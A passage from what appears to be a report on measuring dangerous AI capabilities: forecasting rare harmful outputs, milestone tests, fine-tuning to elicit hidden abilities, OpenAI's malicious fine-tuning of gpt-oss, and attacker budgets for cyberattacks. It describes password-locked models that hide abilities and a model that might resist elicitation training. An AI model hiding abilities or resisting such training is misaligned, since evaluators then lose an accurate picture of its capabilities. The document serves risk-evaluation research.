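In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, used probabilities instead of counts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so they could calculate how likely a particular harmful answer was even if the model never produced it. They did this for many queries and used the highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

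The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. If the line holds, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, from −6 to −4. The method would forecast exponents of −2.67 for 10,000 queries and −1.78 for 100,000, which are chances of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

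Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions involving ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

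The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the earlier 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

The forecasts also assume that the test queries resemble those in real use and that attackers don't adapt to what they learn. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular answer or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful help. The method can estimate how often a model will give dangerous information across a huge number of short conversations, but it can't forecast what an agent would achieve in a single run a thousand times longer.

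### Milestones and expert help

Agents rarely complete long tasks, so in 2024 Google DeepMind researchers proposed ways to estimate the chance of success from smaller parts of the work. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these methods, in which testers divide the task into ordered milestones, set up the starting position for each, and run the agent from there a few times. If the agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, multiplying the rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the task. Measuring this directly would take tens of thousands of full attempts, but a few dozen runs per milestone would give a rough estimate.

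In Google DeepMind's other method, the model proposes several actions at each difficult step and a human expert picks the best one. The model wouldn't have this help in real use, so testers discount the result. If they divide the chance of success by the number of options at each of these steps, a success that needed four choices, each among 16 options, counts as a 1 in 65,536 chance. This assumes that only one option at each step would have worked. If half the options at each step were good enough, the model would succeed 1 time in 16 by choosing at random.

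Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that Højmark and colleagues later tested these methods and found that they underestimate success. Multiplying milestone rates tends to give low estimates because agents may skip milestones, find other routes or recover from mistakes.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* examines what evaluators can conclude when an agent fails every milestone test, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a clean sheet. The answer depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. Let p be the chance of passing each of k milestones and B the number of attempts at individual milestones. When these chances are small enough, the probability of completing the task is approximately

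- B × p^k if every failure sends the agent back to the start
- (B × p)^k / k! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed

Suppose an agent fails ten tests at each of four milestones, and a developer wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The tests support this claim for up to 169 attempts (185 with a more precise calculation) if failures erase all progress, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

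An agent with a 5% chance at each milestone would fail all 40 tests about 13% of the time. Given 100 attempts, it would have about a 0.06% chance of completing the task if failures erased its progress and a 74% chance if they didn't. (The 74% is calculated exactly, because the approximation fails at this size.) Breaking into a network is probably closer to the second case, since a stolen password usually still works after the next step fails.

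High-budget claims also take more testing to support when the agent keeps its progress after a failure. On a four-milestone task, extending a claim to ten times as many attempts takes ten times as much testing if the agent keeps all its progress, but only about 1.8 times as much if each failure erases all of it. In either case, the probability of success approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, unless the agent has no chance of passing some milestone. No finite number of failed tests can establish that it has no chance, so even if the agent fails every test, the results can support a claim about a stated budget but not about every budget.

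Even for a stated budget, the calculation assumes that the agent can't do better in real use than it did from the positions the testers prepared. This has to hold after any sequence of earlier attempts, even if the agent learns from its mistakes. The milestone tests don't check this assumption.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much help models need by giving them hints. The researchers found that hint level and general capability together predicted benchmark accuracy better than capability alone. They used this relationship to forecast the performance of other models in the same family and to rank models from different families. Only one of the five families consisted of models designed for such comparisons and trained on a single data recipe, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the forecasting error came from the method. They did not test the method on safety evaluations,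 but suggested that others do so.

### When a plateau is evidence of a ceiling

If evaluators can't forecast the high-budget part of a curve, they can raise the budget until the curve flattens. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" based on this idea. It checks whether a model's reach, the share of tasks it solves in at least two attempts, has stopped rising with more compute. Reach is more informative than the average score, which can also rise because a model becomes more reliable on tasks it could already do.

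AISI has also released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough and continues it where uncertainty is high. AISI says this should save money on repeated runs. But more runs at the same token limit only make the estimate for that limit more precise, and they can't show whether a higher limit would change the result.

To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the token limit with the score at half the limit:

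growth = [S(limit) − S(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Performance counted as having plateaued if it grew by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so the last doubling had to add less than about 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 attempts with feedback and 60 without, so a single late success in either set would add 1.7 points to that set's success rate. A plateau therefore means that none of the 60 runs in a set first succeeded between 5 million and 10 million tokens. If the runs were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true gain of almost five points.

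A curve can also flatten because of the test setup. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4's score plateaued without feedback on whether its answers were right, but with feedback it was still rising at the 5-million-token limit. Without feedback, 98% of all runs on this benchmark ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 2% used the whole budget. The curve therefore flattened because models stopped trying new answers, and it provides little evidence about what they could achieve with 5 million tokens of productive work. On TerminalBench, where scores were still rising, 34% of runs without feedback used the whole budget.

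Even on HealthBench, where scores for one long attempt plateaued most clearly, ten shorter attempts with the same total budget scored much higher, so the plateau did not establish a limit on what the model could do. Turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of long histories can also cause plateaus. McFadyen and colleagues also limited each model call to 16,000 reasoning tokens, regardless of the total budget.

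Sometimes the tasks limit the score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both reached a plateau on AISI's 32-step corporate cyber range, probably because Sonnet 4.5 could not do the harder steps and Mythos Preview already completed most of the range, so its score had little room to rise. Only Sonnet 4.5's plateau suggests a model close to the limit of its ability, and a different scaffold might still have raised Sonnet 4.5's score.

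A plateau is much stronger evidence of a ceiling if the failed runs used up their budgets, the test still has unsolved tasks, and the curve stays flat when evaluators add feedback, restart the model or change the scaffold. Even then, the result applies only to that model, so evaluators have to look for a plateau again with each new one. Newer models can often benefit from larger budgets. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study flattened early, while those of newer models generally kept improving.

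## How much fine-tuning adds to measured capability

A flattened capability curve describes one version of a model. Further training produces another version, whose curve may lie well above the original or start rising again. In the earlier notation, this training is spending on a instead of b. Tuning removes refusals and teaches a model to follow the test's format and use its tools, and it can also improve performance on the task itself. Researchers call it eliciting when tuning brings out an ability that the model learned in its original training but seldom showed, and teaching when tuning adds a new one. Evaluators use "eliciting" more broadly, to cover all the work of getting a good result.

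The difference between eliciting a latent ability and teaching a new one matters for a*, the amount of fine-tuning that a threshold assumes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) argues that people with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent ability with very little data and computation. Teaching an ability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. If so, even a small a* covers most latent abilities, and raising it mainly adds abilities that someone would have to teach the model.

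### Why eliciting and teaching look alike

Two models can both score zero on a test before fine-tuning and 60% after it, even if one already had the ability and the other learned it during fine-tuning. The scores alone can't distinguish between these cases.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) suggests an informal test for whether a model has an ability. The model passes if some reasonable prompt brings the ability out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply it. For translation from French, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Finding a reasonable prompt that works shows that the model has the ability, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model lacks it, because nobody can try every prompt.

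A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so in a strict mathematical sense even a weak model "can" write a working exploit. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce in practice, within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They call this set of behaviours the model's accessible support. They classify training as elicitation if it makes these behaviours more frequent, and as creation if it adds new ones to the set.

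Behaviours that are rare but still within reach are easy to misjudge. They almost never appear in a single attempt, so a model that shows them regularly after tuning seems to have learned something new. Li and Liu explain the jump with a standard result about reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original version. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

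p₀ × e^(R/β)

where p₀ is the answer's original probability, R is its reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, and training gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. With β at 1, the success rate rises only to about 0.03%. With β at 0.2 it reaches 1.5%, and with β at 0.1 it reaches 69%. An evaluator would see the model go from almost never solving the problem to usually solving it, even though the original model could have produced every one of those solutions. Ten thousand attempts with the original model would have had a 63% chance of producing at least one correct solution.

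In such a case, tuning saves an attacker thousands of attempts on every target. If the attacker can recognise a successful attempt, this makes no difference under the any-cost rule, because the untuned model would also succeed with enough attempts, but it can make a large difference under the realistic-cost rule, because it may bring the task within b*.

Whether training elicits an ability or creates one also depends on the sampling budget. A solution that a model produces once in 10,000 attempts is practically out of reach for someone who can make only 100, so for that person the same training would count as creating an ability. A policy that covers "latent" abilities but not "new" ones therefore still needs to specify a sampling budget to tell them apart.

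The type of training also doesn't settle whether fine-tuning adds a capability or brings out an existing one. Li and Liu reject the view, often expressed, that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, brings out what is there while reinforcement learning discovers something new. They argue that examples from a stronger model can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced alone, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what the model already did occasionally.

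### Unlimited tuning makes a different model

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights that the original training produced. With enough data and computation, it could overwrite them all. Someone could start from a network of random weights and "tune" it into a frontier model of the same size, since that is how developers make frontier models.

If a threshold allowed any amount of tuning, the highest value of C(b, a) would therefore be about the same for every model with the same architecture, however capable the model was before tuning. The threshold would measure what a rich developer could build with that architecture and would give no information about the model under test. Inference doesn't have this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged, so a model's best performance at any inference budget is a fact about that model.

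The any-cost rule thus needs some limit on a, even if it has none on b. One option is Anthropic's original limit of 1% of training cost. Another natural limit is the cost of getting the same ability without the model, because an attacker who would have to spend more than that has no reason to start from the model.

### Counting bits, examples and parameters

Since scores don't show whether fine-tuning elicited a capability or taught it, Donoway and colleagues measure how much information a model has to learn from its tuning data. They use the same kind of loss as in pretraining, converted to bits. The loss on a question is 1 bit if the model gives the right answer a probability of one half, and zero if it is certain of the right answer.

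Their measure, excess description length (EDL), takes the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, adds these losses up, and subtracts what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The result is roughly how much useful information the model has taken from the data.

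Two hypothetical models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and end at 0.1 bits. The first model drops to 0.1 after five questions because it only had to work out what the task was. Its losses add up to 104.5 bits, and subtracting 100 bits (the final loss of 0.1 over 1,000 questions) leaves an EDL of 4.5 bits. The second model improves steadily over the whole set, so its losses add up to about 550 bits and its EDL is about 450. The second model needed about a hundred times as much information to make the same improvement.

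Simplified models of learning help to interpret EDL. If the answers in the training data are random, a model can memorise them without getting better at new questions, and the expected EDL is zero. Learning the answer format produces a quick early gain that evaluators could mistake for elicited ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

A task may need many separate pieces of knowledge. If there are 100 pieces and each example covers one at random, a model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. A model that can't generalise until then may show little benefit from the first few hundred examples and improve quickly afterwards. An evaluator who stopped tuning early would miss the improvement.

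*Bits That Count* applies EDL to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. It also reports that in many cases a few bits from a single example are enough to achieve a large part of a model's best performance. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

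Another approach limits how many of a model's parameters training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 10,000 is about one in every 700,000. The relationship held across several model families and sizes, and as inference compute increased. If such small changes are enough, most of the gain from full fine-tuning on those tasks must have come from capabilities the model already had.

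These results make a very low a* hard to defend for latent abilities, though they are measured in bits and parameters rather than dollars. One example may be enough to unlock an ability, but finding or writing that example could take an expert. EDL also depends on the training method, and evaluators can calculate it only after they have tuned the model. It helps explain why tuning succeeded, but if tuning fails, the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have used the wrong data.

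### Tests on models with a hidden ability

To learn how often tuning fails in this way, researchers need models whose real ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models in 2024 by training them to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were coding, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.

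On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a multiple-choice answer carries much less information than a worked solution. Fine-tuning on one subject usually recovered performance in others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each.

Poor demonstrations were much less effective. Models tuned on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden level of ability, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of some real evaluations. For example, Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

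Evaluators without good demonstrations can still use reinforcement learning if they can tell right answers from wrong ones. This often recovered most of the locked model's hidden performance, but only when the model already gave some correct answers for training to reward. Results were worse in mathematics, where the locked model gave very few correct answers because the model it was imitating could solve hardly any of the problems. The same difficulty would arise with a dangerous skill that a model almost never shows and that no available expert can demonstrate.

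The hidden abilities in these experiments were probably easier to recover than natural ones, because the researchers had trained the models to perform well when given the password. In a small-scale test, unlocking models that had learned the password rule from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned it later. Since the ability was always present, the experiments show how well fine-tuning elicits existing abilities and provide no evidence about how much it can teach.

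In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues used password-locked models to compare worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to Jang, Falck and colleagues in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Such rankings depend partly on how the models are locked. Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that their own models were a poor test of prompting because they had made no special effort to protect those models against jailbreaks.

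### Tuning compared with prompts, scaffolds and extra attempts

On ordinary models, the broadest comparison dates from 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that improve different skills on different benchmarks, so they converted each improvement into training compute. If a model trained with C operations matches, after an enhancement, an unenhanced model trained with C′ operations, then

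compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much on that benchmark as five times the training compute would have. The table shows some of the paper's estimates and gives the compute used for tuning as a share of the original training compute.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time tuning cost | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
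| Tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on factual questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold | Over 10 on coding | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained verifier | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
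| Tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning did not clearly improve measured capability more than prompts and scaffolds did. The methods differed mainly in when the user pays. Fine-tuning usually had a one-time cost and left the price of each run unchanged, while prompts and scaffolds made every run more expensive. If fine-tuning costs $50,000 and a scaffold brings the same improvement but raises the price of a run from $1 to $80, the scaffold is cheaper only for an attacker with fewer than about 630 targets, assuming one run per target.

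Most of the tuning in the survey used less than 1% of the original training compute, and some used less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Anthropic's 1% limit from the same year would have covered most of the techniques, but not the tuning on scientific text, which produced one of the largest gains in mathematics. That tuning used about a tenth of the original training compute, a scale at which fine-tuning starts to resemble a continuation of the original training.

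Davidson and colleagues took their results from other papers, and most of their figures are lower bounds. Most enhancements help in a narrow area, so a gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model as capable overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. One also can't multiply the gains together, because nobody knew how well the techniques would combine.

The figures are also out of date. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so outsiders who add these abilities gain much less than they did in 2023. A study of a more recent model indicates how much they may still gain.

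### OpenAI's worst-case tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards or tune it for harm, which is a risk of open weights in general (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to do both to the larger model before its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

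Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could do a lot of extra training on an existing model but couldn't build one as capable from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which they considered the best available to them, to make separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. They also made a version in which they changed only the refusals.

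In biology, the largest change came on free-response questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After tuning, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the tuned model still scored below the expert baseline of 54%, even though the researchers had added training data to address that weakness.

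Wallace and colleagues compared the tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold for biology. On OpenAI's biology tests, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on a single test and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

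Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browsing tool, so the large jump from zero to above the expert baseline is little evidence that the model gained new knowledge. An evaluator who started from a low-refusal version with a browser would have found a much smaller improvement.

Fine-tuning added little to measured cybersecurity capability. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could add nothing, and browsing helped the tuned model make progress only 4% of the time. Scores on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and abandoning good approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more cybersecurity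 training did little to fix these weaknesses, because the model had already been trained extensively as an agent.

Because they also tried other methods on the same model, the study allows a direct comparison:

- Supervised tuning on another model's successful solutions brought no improvement on the hacking exercises.
- A scaffold that generated several possible next steps and picked the best one improved results only slightly.
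- Letting several copies of the model vote on multiple-choice biology questions did not help.
- Repeated attempts did help on the hacking exercises, but slowly. A fitted curve suggested that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones.

An attacker privately searching open-source code for flaws could make 367 attempts, but that many attempts against a live system would probably attract attention. So depending on the target, spending on repeated attempts could have mattered more for this model than spending on tuning.

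The result may not carry over to newer models. AISI found that large token budgets improved performance on cyber tasks much more for models from around November 2025 onward, after gpt-oss came out. If a model benefits from a long run, tuning that keeps it from stopping early could improve its performance more than such tuning did for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also listed reasons they might not have brought out their own model's full ability. Their training data was fairly small and included no newly discovered real-world software flaws, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

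The comparison with other open models is biased in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with other models that had not been fine-tuned, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. Even so, they found that on most biology tests some existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

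OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field even after tuning, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). METR (2025) reviewed the method while the work was under way and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it had adopted. On METR's advice, OpenAI added tuning data closer to the protocol test and published a plot of performance against inference for one evaluation.

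METR also pointed out an important gap in the threat model. If a biology start-up heavily retrained gpt-oss for its own legitimate research and then published the new weights, an attacker could download a much more capable model without paying for any of the tuning. OpenAI had placed this case out of scope. For open-weight models, a* should arguably include what other people might spend on tuning versions they release, which could far exceed the attacker's own budget.

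### Recovering knowledge that developers filtered out

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model has already learned, developers could protect open models by keeping dangerous material out of the original training data. An attacker would then have to teach the model that material instead of just drawing it out.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological content out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained on the full datasets, and found no clear loss of biological skill in gpt-oss. The halving had therefore achieved little. More reassuringly, they also inferred that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training the model on more biology data.

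*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test using Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. When training Evo 2, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The test examined how much of the excluded knowledge fine-tuning could restore.

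How much fine-tuning improved Evo 2's predictions depended on how far the model had to generalise. When the tuning data included close relatives of a virus but not the virus itself, Evo 2 needed less than one hour of tuning on a single high-end chip to predict that virus about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. When the data included only more distant relatives, much longer tuning reduced perplexity by about 20% in one case, which left it still above the harmless baseline, and made no significant difference in another.

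Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 ranked the effects of mutations in human viruses. After about 29 hours of fine-tuning on one chip, its average correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses. They could also extract comparable predictions from Evo 2's internal activations without tuning it, which suggests that the filtering had not removed all of the relevant knowledge.

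Compared with that baseline, the filter gave little protection. The recovered skill was modest in absolute terms, with a correlation of 0.164 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Predicting sequences and ranking mutations also fall far short of designing a working virus. The study shows that removing data may not raise *a* by much when related material remains, and that the cost of recovery varies widely within the same field. A developer who relies on filtering would need to measure that cost for each ability of concern.

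### Why failed tuning does not set an upper bound

Evaluators don't always include tuning when they test open models. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. They gave the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the 32-step corporate network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

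UK AISI and CAISI described these results as preliminary and reported none for a fine-tuned version. Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the attacks, so removing refusals would probably have added little. The effect of training it specifically for such attacks is unknown. The gpt-oss study suggests that the gain could be small, but gpt-oss couldn't complete even much simpler networks without hints, whereas Kimi K3 could already finish this one occasionally. According to Li and Liu, reinforcement learning can make such occasional successes common.

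Even thorough fine-tuning gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that the result can still serve as a practical upper bound on what human attackers could get from the model if the evaluators have more labour and skill than the attackers they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time specialists, for example, probably outmatches all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. But no team can stand in for the whole research community, which may publish a better tuning method after the test ends.

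It is harder to bound what a model might do by itself, because evaluators must then bring out every ability it could show in use. Redwood Research worries about ordinary training failures, such as having too few examples or training a model to imitate people when it would do better with its own approach. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training on human demonstrations might have made them worse. A model might also resist training meant to reveal its abilities, as Jang and colleagues warn, and this possibility makes fine-tuning even less reliable as an upper bound on capability.

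Developers can allow for better fine-tuning methods by forecasting them and by retuning and retesting the model as new methods appear. If retesting shows that a model on the developer's own servers has become dangerous, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw access. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Tests before an open release therefore have to allow for fine-tuning methods that don't exist yet.

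## Setting a budget from what users and attackers can afford

The amount of tuning and inference an evaluator should allow for depends on who might use the model. A threat model describes such a person or group and what they want to do. To set b* and a* from it, the evaluator must specify who the actor is, how they access the model, how much money and skill they have, how many attempts they can make, and what each attempt costs.

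If an actor has M dollars to spend on AI and n targets, and spends a* on adapting the model, then

b* = (M − a*) / n

This is the earlier formula for total cost, a + nb, solved for b. Writing it out lets people argue about each figure separately, which is hard with a phrase like "realistic attacker".

### Attackers and their money

One list of attackers' budgets comes from computer security. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses five tiers that RAND, an American research organisation, set out in 2024 to describe who might steal a model's weights.

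| Tier | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One, with limited security experience | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Lone professional | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
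| Top state agency, highest priority | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The crime syndicate resembles the attacker in the EU Code's security section. These sums pay for a whole operation, and the model is only one expense. If the syndicate's budget has to cover wages, ten professionals on an assumed $150,000 a year would cost $750,000 over six months, leaving $250,000 for everything else.

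Company thresholds for biological weapons are less useful for setting a budget. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares its members' definitions, none of which specifies an amount of money.

Skill is becoming a weaker guide to what an attacker can do, at least in hacking. The cases in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* include a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits on a large scale. According to the Anthropic report the article covers, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. If so, an evaluator can't assume that people in the lower tiers will attempt only simple attacks, and money matters more in telling the tiers apart.

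Criminals can also pay for attacks with the proceeds of earlier ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. For someone like this, b* depends more on expected income than on savings. If one victim in twenty pays $100,000 (both figures invented), a break-in is worth $5,000 on average, and the attacker can profitably spend almost that much on each.

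### What each form of access allows

The form of access limits inference and adaptation in different ways.

- A chat subscriber pays a flat fee, so the provider's usage limit determines b*. If a $20 plan includes usage that would cost $200 at per-token prices (invented figures), the evaluator should count $200. The subscriber can improve the prompts but can't retrain the model.
- A customer of the programming interface (API) pays for each token, can start many runs at once, and can place the model in a scaffold of their own.
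- A fine-tuning service adds retraining, but the provider can inspect the training data and turn the job down.
- Someone with open or stolen weights can remove refusals and retrain the model freely. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, notes that people can run open models on their own or rented computers, which makes misuse harder to monitor. No provider can close their account after a suspicious run.
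- The developer's own staff have all these options, as well as the methods and data that produced the model.

Evaluators can't tell much about users from how they access a model. Anthropic's risk scores for accounts are higher for APIs and coding agents because of what these make possible, but Anthropic found that the platform an actor used did not correlate with the actor's risk level. The type of scaffolding was a more lasting sign of risk. An evaluator who assumes that chat users are harmless amateurs and API users are professionals would often be wrong.

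As METR warned about gpt-oss, actors can also benefit from adaptation they don't pay for. Irregular's *Threat Models* has a separate category for tools built by third parties, such as an automated attack tool. A novice who downloads a good scaffold or a tuned open model spends nothing on it, so this doesn't reduce M in the budget formula, but the evaluator still has to include the scaffold or model in the test.

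### From cost per attempt to cost per success

The number of attempts depends on whether the target changes after a failure. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a copied program, which an attacker can try to break as often as they like. A live login page may lock the account after a few failures. For targets like this, the paper assumes a single attempt, so the attacker has to improve the model beforehand on practice targets, which moves spending from b to a.

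Wei, Stroebl and colleagues raised an open coding model's success on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% from its starting level, with a budget of eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and no help from a stronger model. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, this costs $24. The exercises came from a competition for high-school students, so the same budget might achieve much less on harder targets.

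When an attacker can retry freely, the useful figure is

cost per success = c / p

where c is the average cost of an attempt and p is the success rate. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, if the attempts are independent. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the measure this way for language models in general. If a model never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* applies the same idea to security tests. On a challenge involving misused cryptography, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. On a harder challenge that involved moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success. Even RAND's amateur could afford the $224, although a 1.7% success rate looks like near-total failure.

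The average cost per success can mislead an evaluator estimating an attacker's budget. An attacker needs about 2.3 times that average, or roughly $515 for the cryptography challenge, to have a 90% chance of success. The success rate may also be uncertain. If the 1.7% rate came from one success in 60 runs, for example, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04% to 9%, and the cost per success could be between about $43 and $9,000.

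A test with no successes still gives a lower limit on the cost per success. After n failed attempts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate p is below about 3/n, so the cost per success is at least about a third of the money spent on the test. To show that a task costs more than $1,000 per success, the evaluator would have to spend about $3,000 on failed runs, and to show that it costs more than $1 million, about $3 million. Irregular recommends reporting how much testers spent on an unsolved task, since giving up after $2 is much weaker evidence that the task is expensive than giving up after $10,000.

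The cost per success also depends on when a run stops. Runs in AISI's March 2026 study cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. On difficult challenges, the cost per success was high at small budgets because few runs succeeded. It fell as budgets grew, then rose again when further tokens mostly prolonged runs that had already gone wrong. On Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average. If all of them finished within $10, an attacker who stopped every run at $10 would pay about $240 per success instead of $965.

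These figures leave out the cost of checking the result. If checking each attempt costs q, the cost per success is (c + q) / p. In many attacks q is close to zero, because the attacker can easily tell whether they got into the system. For research and weapons work, q can be much larger than c.

### A lone novice

An amateur with $1,000 who can't retrain a model might want to break into any of five small organisations. With a* at zero, b* is $200 per target, which pays for 20 runs at AISI's average of $10 each. If each run succeeds 2% of the time (an invented rate) and the attacker can retry, they have a 33% chance of breaking into a particular target and an 87% chance of breaking into at least one of the five.

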